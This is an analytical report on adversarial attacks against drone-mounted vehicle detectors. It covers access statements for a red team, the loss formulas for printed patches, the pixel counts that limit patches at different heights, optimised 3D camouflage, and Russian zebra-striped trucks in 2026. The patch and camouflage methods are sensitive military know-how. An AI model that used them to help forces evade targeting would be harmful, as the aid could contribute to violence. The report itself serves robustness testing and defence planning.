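An invented example illustrates the four questions. A small strike drone searches roads for military trucks with a daylight camera and a thermal camera. Civilian lorries, buses and cars use the same roads. The drone flies at about 300 metres, where the ground sample distance is 25 centimetres for the daylight camera and 40 for the thermal one. A detector marks possible trucks in both videos, software fuses the results, and an operator approves each strike. The developers started from a public base model, added their own pictures, and update the model every month.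 The enemy has recovered several wrecks, but the engineers have no sign that it has extracted the model from any of them.

| Question | Answer for this enemy | Evidence | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it touch? | Its trucks and their covers, loads and engine heat; objects beside the road; smoke; the radio link; civilian vehicles that pass its checkpoints. It cannot reach the files, the labels or the operator's screen. | It holds the roads and has jammers. | An intrusion into the developer's network |
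| What does it know? | Both camera types, the image resolution, the usual height and a short list of likely base models. It doesn't know the parameters, the threshold or the added pictures. | Wrecks, brochures and public models | A readable memory chip, or a leak from the developer |
| What can it observe? | Which trucks drones attack, usually within minutes. It sees some of the drones that fly on, and never a score. | Reports from crews and lookouts | A working captured drone, or published videos with detector boxes |
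| How often can it repeat? | Dozens of overflights a week across many trucks, with unlimited computing at home. A monthly update may cancel what it has learned. | Recent flight records | More drone flights, or slower updates |

This enemy has hidden-box access. Testers can also use the statement to rule some attacks in or out before anyone prints a pattern. A design that differs from its background only in colour will be nearly invisible to the thermal camera, which records heat, so the enemy must find another way to defeat that sensor or hope that the fusion software gives more weight to the daylight camera. DARPA likewise expects its red team to consider several sensors at once. At 30 observed overflights a week, the enemy would need more than six weeks to confirm the 60-to-40 effect, and by then the monthly update would have replaced the model. The new model may well keep the old weakness,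 particularly if it comes from the same base, but the enemy can't be sure.

The statement should include civilian traffic because it widens what the enemy can do. The enemy can move ammunition in an ordinary lorry, which no detector for military trucks can be expected to flag, and can alter other people's vehicles. Any test built from this statement has to count civilian vehicles wrongly detected as military, as well as missed military trucks.

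The table covers only the outsider, and the intruder needs a separate statement.

### Assuming too much or too little

Many planners will be tempted to assume that the enemy knows everything, and security researchers have a good argument for doing so. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge of a defence, because a defence that withstands such an attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but not the reverse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* would grant the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model. Both papers are about judging whether a defence is sound, and a defence that fails only when its design leaks is a poor one.

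The argument for white-box testing helps less when a planner has to decide whether to field a system next month, as planners often do. If the drone's detector passes a white-box test, the planner learns something valuable, but an ordinary detector will very probably fail. Failure shows only that a well-informed attacker could beat the detector, which was likely before the test. A commander might then reject a drone that would have worked well against the actual enemy, or delay it to add a defence against patterns too large for anyone to print. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, note that much academic work on adversarial AI ignores operational conditions and may fail in real situations.

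White-box robustness also implies black-box robustness only against the same kinds of change. A detector may resist every small, computed change to its input pixels and still miss a truck under a tarpaulin. A white-box test limited to computed patterns is therefore not a worst case, even though the red team has full access to the model.

Assuming that the enemy knows nothing is the opposite mistake. Even if the model is secret, a red team needs to test more than standard camouflage and a few random patterns. Despite its limits, the CIFAR-10 experiment shows why, since an attacker with no inside knowledge cut accuracy from 73 to 18 per cent. The drone's enemy knows more than that attacker in some ways, because it has wrecks and a list of likely base models.

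A hidden-box test can also understate the threat if the red team has too little time. Suya and colleagues found that transfer attacks look weaker when researchers cap the number of computing steps, and that some succeed more often when given a fixed running time instead. For the strike drone, a hidden-box red team should have a set of trucks to photograph, the public base models, the camera details from the wrecks and several months to prepare. A team with only a weekend and a printer will probably fail, but that would be little evidence that an enemy with a research institute would fail too.

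Testers of the strike drone would do best to treat hidden-box access as the main case and run a smaller white-box test to see how much a readable captured drone would help the enemy. The two results give a range for the damage, provided both red teams may use the same physical means, such as paint and fabric. If the white-box team does hardly better in the field, the developers can worry less about the enemy recovering wrecks. If it does far better, protecting the memory chip becomes urgent.

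The developers might also plan to replace the model after a capture. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this on CIFAR-10 by splitting the training data three ways and training three models, so that Blue could discard a stolen one and deploy another. Each model had less data to learn from, and under the uninformed attack these models scored only 10 to 12 per cent, against 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. The replacement therefore did barely better than the stolen full model, which scored 8 per cent. Models that share training data would avoid this loss, but an attack on one would probably transfer better to the next. The planner should therefore test the strike drone's replacement model against patterns computed on the captured one before relying on it.

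## Printed patches: how they are made and when they still work from the air

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern of limited size, computed to make a model make mistakes. It suits an enemy that controls little beyond its own trucks, because a crew can fix a printed sheet to a truck's roof without access to the opponent's network. The attacker in RAND's CIFAR-10 experiment changed every pixel of a picture slightly, whereas a patch designer can change only the pixels inside the patch, but by as much as the printer allows.

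Most of the successful demonstrations of printed patches were at ground level, with a face, a pedestrian or a road sign close to the camera. Only a few teams have photographed printed patches from above. Their results differ widely, partly because the patches covered different numbers of pixels and partly because the researchers compared them with different baselines.

### Computing the pattern

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) made patches to hide cars from an overhead detector called YOLOv3. The detector gives each candidate box an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. The researchers photographed the place where the cars would stand and ran the detector to find the cars in the photographs. They then filled a patch with random colours. A program pasted the patch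 onto every car in a photograph, ran the detector again and worked out how each colour would have to change to lower the scores. It adjusted the colours slightly, leaving the detector unchanged, and moved on to the next photograph.

The program needs a single number to reduce, called the loss:

L(x′, P) = max(S) + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

P is the patch, and x′ is a photograph with the patch pasted in. S is the set of objectness scores for all the boxes in x′. If the highest score, max(S), falls below the detector's threshold, the detector reports no car in the picture. The weights δ and γ set how much the other two terms count.

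NPS is the non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce:

NPS(P) = Σ min ‖p − c‖

Here p is the colour of one patch pixel, given as red, green and blue values from 0 to 1, and c is a colour from a list of printable colours. The formula adds up the distance from each pixel in the patch to its nearest printable colour. Suppose the program tries pure green, (0, 1, 0), for a pixel, and the nearest printable green is (0.2, 0.6, 0.3). The distance is √(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09), or about 0.54, so the program will keep that green only if it lowers the detector's score enough to outweigh the penalty.

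TV is total variation, which penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

TV(P) = Σ √((p(u,v) − p(u+1,v))² + (p(u,v) − p(u,v+1))²)

The letters u and v give a pixel's position in the patch, and the sum runs over all positions and all three colours. A sheet of one colour scores zero, and random speckle scores high. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used the same loss with δ = 0.01 and γ = 2.5, and tested the effect of the smoothness term. Without it, strips placed around a car cut the objectness scores by 33 per cent on average in simulation. With γ = 1.0 the cut was 81 per cent. With γ = 40 it was only 47 per cent, because the strips had become almost a single colour.

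A pattern computed for one photograph will usually fail in the next, because the sun has moved or the car has turned. Patch designers therefore use expectation over transformation, which means minimising the average loss over many viewing conditions:

P* = the P that minimises E[L(x′, P)]

P* is the finished patch, and E is the average over the training photographs and random changes to the pasted patch. Du and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added random noise. They also added artificial snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves to the pictures.

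A patch averaged over many pictures is weaker in any one of them. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera measured this in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), using a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as vehicle or background instead of drawing boxes. They chose 24 simulated overhead pictures and computed a separate patch for each, using only printable colours, and every patch succeeded. A single printable patch that had to work for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures. An enemy has to use a single patch of this kind, because it doesn't know which picture the drone will take.

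Shrestha and colleagues also found that a generic list of printable colours poorly matches what a real printer produces. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and measured the results, which were on average about 46 per cent less saturated than the colours specified. Patches computed using only the measured colours were reliably weaker against two of four detectors.

An enemy with hidden-box access would have to run these calculations on a surrogate and hope the resulting patterns also work on the target. Earlier work that Du and colleagues review gives mixed evidence. Patterns transferred poorly in both directions between YOLOv2, an older detector in the same family, and Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector of another design. Patterns computed on either one transferred well to some other detectors.

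### How many pixels the patch gets

A patch can affect the detector only through the pixels that record it. For a camera pointing straight down, the number follows from the height and the lens:

ground width = 2 × height × tan(view angle ÷ 2)

ground sample distance = ground width ÷ pixels across the image

pixels across the patch = patch width ÷ ground sample distance

From a height of 100 metres, a camera with a 60-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip of ground 115 metres wide. Each pixel therefore covers 6 centimetres, and a 2-metre patch spans about 33 pixels. The table gives the same figures for other heights and includes a vehicle 5 metres long.

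| Height | Ground sample distance | Pixels across a 2 m patch | Pixels in the whole patch | Pixels along a 5 m vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.8 cm | 111 | about 12,300 | 277 |
| 100 m | 6 cm | 33 | about 1,100 | 83 |
| 300 m | 18 cm | 11 | about 120 | 28 |
| 1,000 m | 60 cm | 3 | about 11 | 8 |

A designer may work with a pattern of 256 by 256 points, but from 300 metres the camera blends them into about 120 pixels in total. Most of the computed detail disappears, while the vehicle is 28 pixels across, which may be enough for a detector. Because the patch has to fit on the vehicle, it always covers fewer pixels than the vehicle does.

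Shrestha and colleagues simulated nearly overhead views of a 2-metre patch on vehicle roofs, which give a rough idea of how many pixels a patch needs. From 19 to 30 metres, the patch defeated one segmentation model in 69 per cent of the views where the model would otherwise have found the vehicle. The rate fell to 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, 7 per cent at 40 to 50 and 4 per cent at 50 to 63. The simulated camera had a wider lens than the one in the table, so these heights don't carry over directly to that camera. The patch worked well when it spanned roughly 47 to 75 pixels and had almost stopped working at 23 to 28. Each height band had only 55 to 68 usable views of three vehicles, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

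Patches also work less well when seen at an angle. When a camera at a height of 300 metres views a truck 60 degrees from vertical, the truck is 600 metres away and its flat roof appears half as deep, so the 11-pixel patch shrinks to about 5.5 by 3 pixels. In the same simulations, the success rate fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

The defender controls most of these quantities. A lens with a 6-degree view would give the 2-metre patch about 37 pixels from 1,000 metres, so a sharper camera helps the enemy's patch as well as the detector. But if software shrinks each frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels before running the detector, a patch at 300 metres drops from 11 pixels to fewer than 4. The planner should therefore ask the engineers for the size of the image that reaches the model, which may be much smaller than the camera's advertised image size.

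### RAND's Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of RAND's drone trial. The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California, while a hired drone photographer filmed from above. They recorded 22 video sequences, with and without patches, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some sequences, the drone climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep. The sun was bright, the Jeep threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of it.

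The researchers attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They trained the others further on overhead images: satellite pictures from xView, aerial pictures from Cars Overhead with Context, and drone pictures of a Humvee in the Californian desert. None of the training sets had a "Jeep" class, and the xView model often labeled the Jeep a building. Without patches, the models still located the Jeep in most frames, whatever label they gave it.

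The team made the patches with a method published by Lee and Kolter, which maximises the detector's overall error, whereas the method above lowers its highest score. The designer doesn't need labelled pictures, because the program treats the detector's answers on the unaltered picture as correct and adjusts the patch to make its new answers differ from them. The team also applied expectation over transformation and kept the colours within a printable range.

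Zhang and colleagues report that patches pasted into the image files cut detection rates to nearly zero on all three further-trained models. The team then printed the patches and fixed them to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route. The printed patches disturbed the models only up to roughly 100 feet (about 30 metres). At that height, for example, models drew boxes around two parts of the Jeep as if it were two objects. Any higher, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect vanished. In both tests, the attacker knew everything about the models.

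Hartnett and colleagues go further and call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". This is fair if the aim was to make the Jeep disappear, since a Jeep that shows up as two objects is still easy to find. But they caution that some of their evaluation was qualitative and that they didn't explore the settings systematically. Most of the footage came from 400 feet, where the patches could not work, so there is less evidence from low altitudes, and it comes from one vehicle at one site.

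Zhang and colleagues describe full knowledge of the model as the best case for the attacker, but the attacker lacked good pictures. The team computed the patches on the public training sets, which showed other vehicles in other places, sometimes from much further away. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions were less than ideal for both sides. A real enemy could fly its own drone over its own trucks and compute patches on those pictures. An access statement should therefore list pictures of the scene separately from knowledge of the model.

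### Patches that worked from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues gave their attacker those pictures. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres, then computed a patch for each place. One design was a 1,189 by 841 millimetre sheet for the car's roof. The other used three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. A driver can park between the strips without altering the car.

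In their examples, two cars in the car park scored above 0.9 without patches and 0.315 and 0.396 with patches on their roofs. A car in the side street went from 0.914 to 0.288 with strips around it. All three scores fell below 0.5, the threshold the researchers used when they first located the cars. The printed patches worked at greater heights than RAND's, though differences in cameras, detectors and patch sizes make the heights hard to compare. The method suits an army hiding vehicles in a depot, which it can photograph for weeks beforehand, better than a convoy, which has to pass through many places that it may not have photographed.

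Woo and Lee used the same detector design, patch sizes and heights to test whether the patch placement that works best in simulation also works best in print. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that summarises precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. They also measured the average cut in objectness scores. For printed patches, they divided the average score with the patch by the average score without it. The table gives the simulated results for patches computed without artificial weather, and the printed results for the side street.

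| Placement | Average precision with a computed patch (56.2 with none) | Cut in objectness score, simulated | Share of score left, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 6.0 | 73 per cent | 20 to 34 per cent |
| Three strips around the car | 7.5 | 86 per cent | 43 and 75 per cent |
| Two strips, one on each side | 10.9 | 67 per cent | Not tested |

The three strips cut scores most in simulation, but the roof sheet cut them more when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground must be precisely aligned with the car, whereas a roof sheet moves with it. A red team that used simulation to pick one design for a field trial could therefore choose one that works less well in print. But the printed roof sheet was less consistent than the table suggests. In the car park, it left 21, 51 and 75 per cent of the score in different conditions.

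The printed results may also be older than the paper, because the table's caption cites Du and colleagues and the locations and heights match the 2021 trial. A planner shouldn't count the two papers as independent evidence that printed patches work from these heights.

Woo and Lee conclude that adding artificial rain, fog and snow while computing a patch doesn't help, because patches computed without weather cut objectness scores more. But patches computed with weather lowered average precision more in all three placements. On the roof, average precision fell to 4.1 with them and 6.0 with the others. Average precision is closer to what a commander cares about, since it reflects which cars the detector finds, so the objectness result doesn't justify leaving weather out of a red team's preparation.

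### Comparing a patch with a plain sheet

A sheet on a roof hides part of the vehicle whatever is printed on it. To find out what the computed pattern adds, testers need a size-matched control, an object of the same size without the computed pattern. They then subtract:

net effect = failure rate with the patch − failure rate with the control

Woo and Lee included a patch of random colours as a control. Placed on the roof in simulation, it cut average precision from 56.2 to 20.0, while the computed patch cut it to 6.0. The random patch, which requires no knowledge of the model, therefore achieved 72 per cent of the computed patch's reduction. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns, and the objectness scores support them, since the computed patch cut those by 73 per cent and the random patch by only 29 per cent.

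Shrestha and colleagues designed their study around such controls. They rendered ten vehicles in a simulated city, computed patches on seven and tested them on the other three, a box truck and two pickups. The tests covered 2,534 views at heights of about 19 to 63 metres and angles up to 70 degrees from vertical. The control was an ordinary cargo-style marking of the same 2-metre size. They computed one patch with a standard set of colours and another with the colours their printer could reproduce. The table shows how often each detector missed a vehicle it had detected with nothing on it.

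| Detector | Control | Standard colours | Net effect | Printable colours | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.3% | 1.9 points | 5.1% | 1.7 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.1 points | 2.9% | 1.8 points |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.8% | 1.9 points | 5.3% | 0.4 points |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.3% | 2.6 points | 4.1% | 0.5 points |

No net effect on the detectors exceeded 2.6 points. The researchers had full access to RetinaNet when they computed the patches, but the patches were not visibly more effective against it than against the detectors they reached only by transfer. The patches affected segmentation models more, with one net effect of about 60 points, although that model had found only 27 per cent of the vehicles to begin with.

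These detectors held up far better than the one in Woo and Lee's simulations, but the patch also had a harder task. It had to work on unfamiliar vehicles from many heights and angles while resembling a cargo marking. Woo and Lee's patches needed to work on only one street from about one height. A patch can probably be either very effective in narrow conditions or less effective across a wide range of them, and a planner has to decide which kind the enemy could use.

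The choice of control can also change the measured net effect. Against one segmentation model, the printable patch succeeded in 12.7 per cent of views and the cargo marking in 0.1 per cent, a net effect of 12.6 points. But a plain grey square of the same size succeeded in 8.2 per cent, which would reduce the net effect to 4.5 points. On the box truck, almost any object on the roof helped the same model, because it had been missing much of the featureless box. Several controls are therefore worth testing, including whatever sheet the enemy has in its stores.

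A commander still needs the total failure rate, because a missed truck matters whether the sheet or the pattern hid it. The net effect helps in choosing a remedy. If most of the failures come from the sheet, keeping the model secret will do little good, and the developers should train it on partly covered vehicles. If most come from the pattern, keeping the model secret and replacing it regularly will help more.

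### Zero successes in 21 photographs

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patch, but at a reduced scale for die-cast model vehicles. An object's size in a picture depends on the ratio of its length to its distance from the camera, so a 20-centimetre model photographed from 1.2 metres looks as large as a 5-metre pickup from 30 metres. The team took 24 pairs of photographs, each with one patched and one unpatched photograph, and 21 pairs matched the simulated range of heights. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 patched photographs.

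Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 21 photographs, the upper bound p on the success rate is 0.133. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, so the test can't exclude that rate. If the patch worked exactly as well in print as in simulation, 21 independent tries would produce no successes about 7 per cent of the time. The bound is also somewhat too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If each pose counts as one independent try, the bound rises to about 0.35.

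The only physical success was in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range, where the detector's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. That fits the idea that patches need many pixels, but it is only one photograph. The study estimates that settling the question would take on the order of 100 pairs, and it makes no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors. Scale models can't reproduce haze, a moving aircraft or the way sunlight reflects from a real truck.

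### How far RAND's verdict reaches

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies. The evidence supports this for distant surveillance. In their scenario, the sensor is 250 kilometres from the target, compared with about 0.4 kilometres in the Jeep trial, and they estimate that a useful patch would have to be at least as large as a football field. Such a patch could protect a building or a parked launcher for a while, but a truck couldn't carry it. Zhang and colleagues also suggest running the detector on each image at several sizes, since a pattern that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

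As a strike drone flies into its target, a patch on the target spans more pixels in the drone's camera. The invented drone from the access statement has a daylight camera with a ground sample distance of 25 centimetres at 300 metres. When it searches from that distance, a 2-metre patch spans 8 pixels, fewer than in any of the simulated views where patches succeeded. At 30 metres, the same patch spans 80 pixels, more than in the simulations where patches did best.

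Whether this helps the enemy depends on how the drone uses its detector. At 20 metres per second, the drone covers the last 30 metres in a second and a half. If the operator has already approved the strike and a tracker is following the truck's outline, a detector failure that late may not matter. If the drone steers by its detector in those last seconds, the patch could make it miss. The drone will probably also approach at a slant, so it may record the truck's front and sides better than its roof. Testing only at the search height would miss these effects, so testers should fly the whole approach and report the patch's size in pixels at each stage.

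RAND's verdict also covers only hiding, because the report left deception, meaning false positives, for later work. The Jeep that appeared as two objects suggests that a patch may add a detection even when it can't remove one. Causing false alarms is also easier in some respects. An enemy can lay the pattern on open ground, where it can be larger than a vehicle's roof. The pattern may also need to fool the detector only briefly, whereas a patch that hides a moving truck has to work in nearly every frame.

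## Optimised camouflage compared with paint, nets and smoke

Optimised camouflage is a pattern that a program has computed to defeat a detector and that covers most of a vehicle or garment. It fills more pixels than a patch fixed to a truck's roof, and some of it stays in view when the drone moves round to the side. The main alternative is conventional concealment, which includes nets, paint, smoke, foliage and heat screens chosen without computing anything against a model. The black-and-white stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in May 2026 need separate treatment because they make a truck easier for people to see.

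### Computing a pattern for a whole vehicle

A program can paste a flat patch onto a photograph, but a pattern wrapped round a truck looks different from every side. The designer needs a 3D model that a program can draw from any angle and in any light. Many earlier methods took their vehicles from CARLA, a driving simulator whose scenes differ from real ones. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, can start from photographs of a real vehicle instead. Their method has four steps:

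1. A program rebuilds the vehicle from photographs as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. Each blob has a surface colour and values for how rough and how metallic it is.
2. The program draws the vehicle from a chosen angle and distance under chosen lighting, and an image model adds a background with matching light.
3. The detector searches the finished picture.
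4. As with a patch, the program adjusts the colours slightly to lower the detector's confidence, then returns to step 2 for another view.

Separating colour from lighting fixed a fault in the team's previous version, which let a blob have one colour when seen from the left and another from the right. That version could therefore produce a pattern that nobody could paint.

Expectation over transformation, the averaging that patch designers use, can produce a pattern that works from most angles but always fails from a few. Lou and colleagues found that three earlier methods failed in similar regions, which they attribute to the vehicle's shape and its uncovered parts. Their program therefore keeps a difficulty score, s, for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and updates it after each use:

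new s = 0.5 × old s + 0.5 × L

L is the loss, which here is the detector's confidence in the box that best matches the vehicle. The program then picks combination i with this probability:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ)

If there were only two combinations, with difficulty scores of 2 and 1, the program would train on the harder one 73 per cent of the time. In simulation, the finished pattern cut average precision across six detectors from 0.613 to 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average precision fell to 0.097 without the difficulty scores and to 0.126 without the lighting model.

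In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) train an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a photograph while keeping its shape, without using a 3D model. One version makes the vehicle look like the ground around it. The other makes it look like something typical of the scene, such as a field or a tree, so that it needn't be repainted whenever it moves. The generator first learns to blend the vehicle in without using a detector, then also learns to lower a particular detector's confidence. The result is an edited picture, which someone would still have to turn into a paint scheme that works from other sides.

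The pattern in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) is much simpler. The program scatters 256 points over a square and gives each a colour from a fixed military-style palette. Every pixel takes the colour of its nearest point, which produces straight-edged cells like those of splinter camouflage. The program can move the points but can't change the colours. A strict nearest-point rule would give it no hint about which way to move them, so it uses weights that are almost, but not quite, all or nothing:

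wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(−dₖ ÷ τ)

Here dᵢ is the pixel's distance from point i, and τ is 0.001. The pixel's colour is the average of all the points' colours, using these weights.

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) designs clothing to hide people from drones. Its program draws a 3D human figure in many poses, sizes and lighting conditions, and penalises colours far from common military ones. The pattern hid the figure from Faster R-CNN in 93 per cent of simulated cases when the program varied the figure's size, but in only 59 per cent when it did not. The simulated camera looked down at only 2 to 18 degrees below the horizontal. At 18 degrees, a drone flying at 30 metres would be about 90 metres away, so these results are little evidence of how well the pattern works from overhead.

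### What the researchers tested outside the computer

None of the four teams tested a full-size vehicle.

| Study | Physical test | Range | Detectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, about 1,200 pictures | 20 to 50 cm, like 5 to 12 m from a real car | YOLOv3 | Average precision fell from 0.913 to 0.284 |
| Fang and colleagues | Patterns projected onto 3D-printed models, 15 pictures | Tabletop | Faster R-CNN | All 15 vehicles scored below the threshold |
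| Yan and colleagues | Printed shirt and trousers on one person, filmed from a drone | Varied, with no figures | Five, including Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 | High success rates, in a chart only |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | None | None | None | None |

The model car is the strongest of these tests, and it shows how much less effective a pattern can be outside the simulator. Against YOLOv3, the detector used to compute it, the pattern left 4 per cent of the original average precision in simulation and 31 per cent on the model. An older method, GCAC, did much worse, with average precision of 0.121 in simulation but 0.562 on the model, and 0.815 in low light. Lou and colleagues include no plain repaint as a control, but one rival pattern is a rough substitute because it covered the car and still left average precision at 0.833. Unusual paint alone therefore didn't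 explain the result, at least for this car and detector. The car also filled far more of the picture than a truck would from 300 metres.

Fang and colleagues' result depends on the threshold. They chose 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the ground-level ones, the values that gave the best balance of precision and recall. Some camouflaged vehicles scored up to about 0.55 from above and 0.71 at ground level, so a detector with a threshold of 0.50 might have found them. They also ran the projector in near darkness, and sunlight on real paint would be a harder test.

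In the clothing trial, every frame of the video counts as a separate try, though neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The study also describes no comparison with the same person in ordinary clothes, so it is hard to tell how often the drone would have missed them anyway.

### Tyres on bombers, then stripes on trucks

Before Russia painted its trucks, it laid old tyres on the wings and bodies of its bombers, as photographs from about August 2023 onwards show. According to Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, his publication TWZ was the first to suggest that the tyres were there to confuse missiles that recognise a target by matching images. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats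 this as confirmation. Moore's statement supports the idea that tyres can work, but Moore gave no figures, and Russia's intention remains an inference.

In late May 2026, pictures began to circulate of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with bold white markings. Newdick describes two patterns, one of broadly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both covered even the wheels. Ukraine was then sending drones against supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, and some of these drones used AI to flag possible targets. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, relaying a Telegraph report, cites a monitoring group that located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

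Explanations of the paint's purpose come from bloggers and outside experts. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a copy of a France 24 report, quotes a Russian military blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. James Patton Rogers, a drone specialist at Cornell University, agreed that the aim was almost certainly to complicate targeting.

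Two experts told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said patterns missing from a detector's training data would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers would retrain the detector and the Russians would then change the pattern. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said Russian forces were constantly testing new camouflage and Ukraine was constantly adapting. He declined to give specifics, and said a human always authorises a strike.

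Ukrainian analysts were more sceptical. According to UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, some pointed out that the Allies designed dazzle paint in the First World War to mislead people using optical rangefinders against large, distant ships. They saw almost no sense in using it against machine vision, which works differently. They are right about the ships, but stripes can confuse a detector for a reason unrelated to rangefinders. Defence Express, a Ukrainian publication that Vesti.bg quotes, made the better objection that the paint will probably do little once a striped truck is in a drone operator's sights, and that an operator using a thermal camera may not even notice it.

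De Cubber and Humphreys may be too confident that detectors will miss a vehicle that looks unfamiliar. The detectors in RAND's desert trial usually found the Jeep even when they mislabelled it, so stripes may change the label more often than they prevent a detection. But if a detector is looking for military trucks on a road with civilian lorries, a wrong label may be enough for a truck to get past. De Cubber explained that developers keep military detectors narrow so that a model trained on military buses doesn't flag school buses. That narrowness could also help a striped truck go unflagged.

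None of this coverage contains a measured effect. The count of 130 strikes in May can't provide one because it leaves out the trucks that drones passed without attacking. Ukraine may have records of those and has good reason not to publish them. Later reports still described only how the trucks looked. In August, TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* reported that Russian military trucks were turning from blue to orange. Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the mayor of Mariupol, said it was unknown whether this was meant to confuse AI or the Russians had run out of blue paint.

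### Five points of comparison

The table compares an enemy's options for protecting a supply truck. Its entries are judgements, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| | Optimised pattern | High-contrast paint | Nets, foliage, smoke and heat screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | The detector or good surrogates, plus accurate printed colours | None beyond the fact that drones use AI | None about the detector, though knowing the sensors helps |
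| Cost and time per vehicle | Highest: tens of square metres of accurate print, cut to fit | A few litres of paint and some hours | Minutes for branches or smoke, hours for a fitted screen |
| Effect on thermal cameras | Slight, unless the pattern uses insulating material | Slight | Large for a good heat screen, variable for the rest |
| Visibility to people | Varies with the design | Very high | Low for a parked truck, though smoke draws attention |
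| How long the effect lasts | Until the colours fade or the detector changes | Until developers retrain the detector | Minutes for smoke, days for cut branches, months for nets |

An enemy's knowledge of the detector matters most for optimised patterns. Lou and colleagues computed theirs on YOLOv3, and in simulation it transferred very well to several ordinary detectors, such as YOLOX, whose average precision fell from 0.740 to 0.033. It transferred poorly to two larger, more general models. Average precision fell only from 0.899 to 0.742 on DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 on GLIP. *When appearance and motion disagree* found a similar drop in effectiveness with patches for boat hulls. With full access to the detectors, the patch made them miss 18 to 23 per cent of the boats they had found before, but a transformer left out of the computation missed only 5 to 8 per cent. Each of these percentages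 rests on fewer than 40 images, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The materials and work needed can only be estimated roughly. A truck 8 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high has about 83 square metres of roof, sides and ends. Painting half of that area white takes about 4 litres of paint, if a litre covers 10 square metres. A computed pattern also has to line up across doors, wheels and windows, though the enemy needs to compute it only once for each type of truck.

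Optimised patterns also need accurate colours. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reports that patterns with the computed cells but a different palette worked no better than random ones. Changing a single colour did less harm, but lightening one dark green still raised the detector's average precision by up to 0.17. Fading or a coat of dust could therefore remove the benefit of optimisation, whereas a dusty net still hides what is under it.

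Newdick expects paint to affect infrared sensors less than daylight cameras, especially at longer wavelengths. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the London think tank's extract from the same France 24 report, says the effect depends partly on whether crews combine the paint with thermal camouflage. In strong sun, dark stripes warm up more than white ones, so the pattern may show faintly on a thermal camera by day and fade at night. The hot engine and exhaust stand out either way. Computed patterns can also work in infrared if they use insulation instead of ink. The Voronoi study describes earlier clothing that fooled thermal detectors with aerogel, a very light insulator. Ordinary smoke may block a daylight camera but let through much of the heat radiation.

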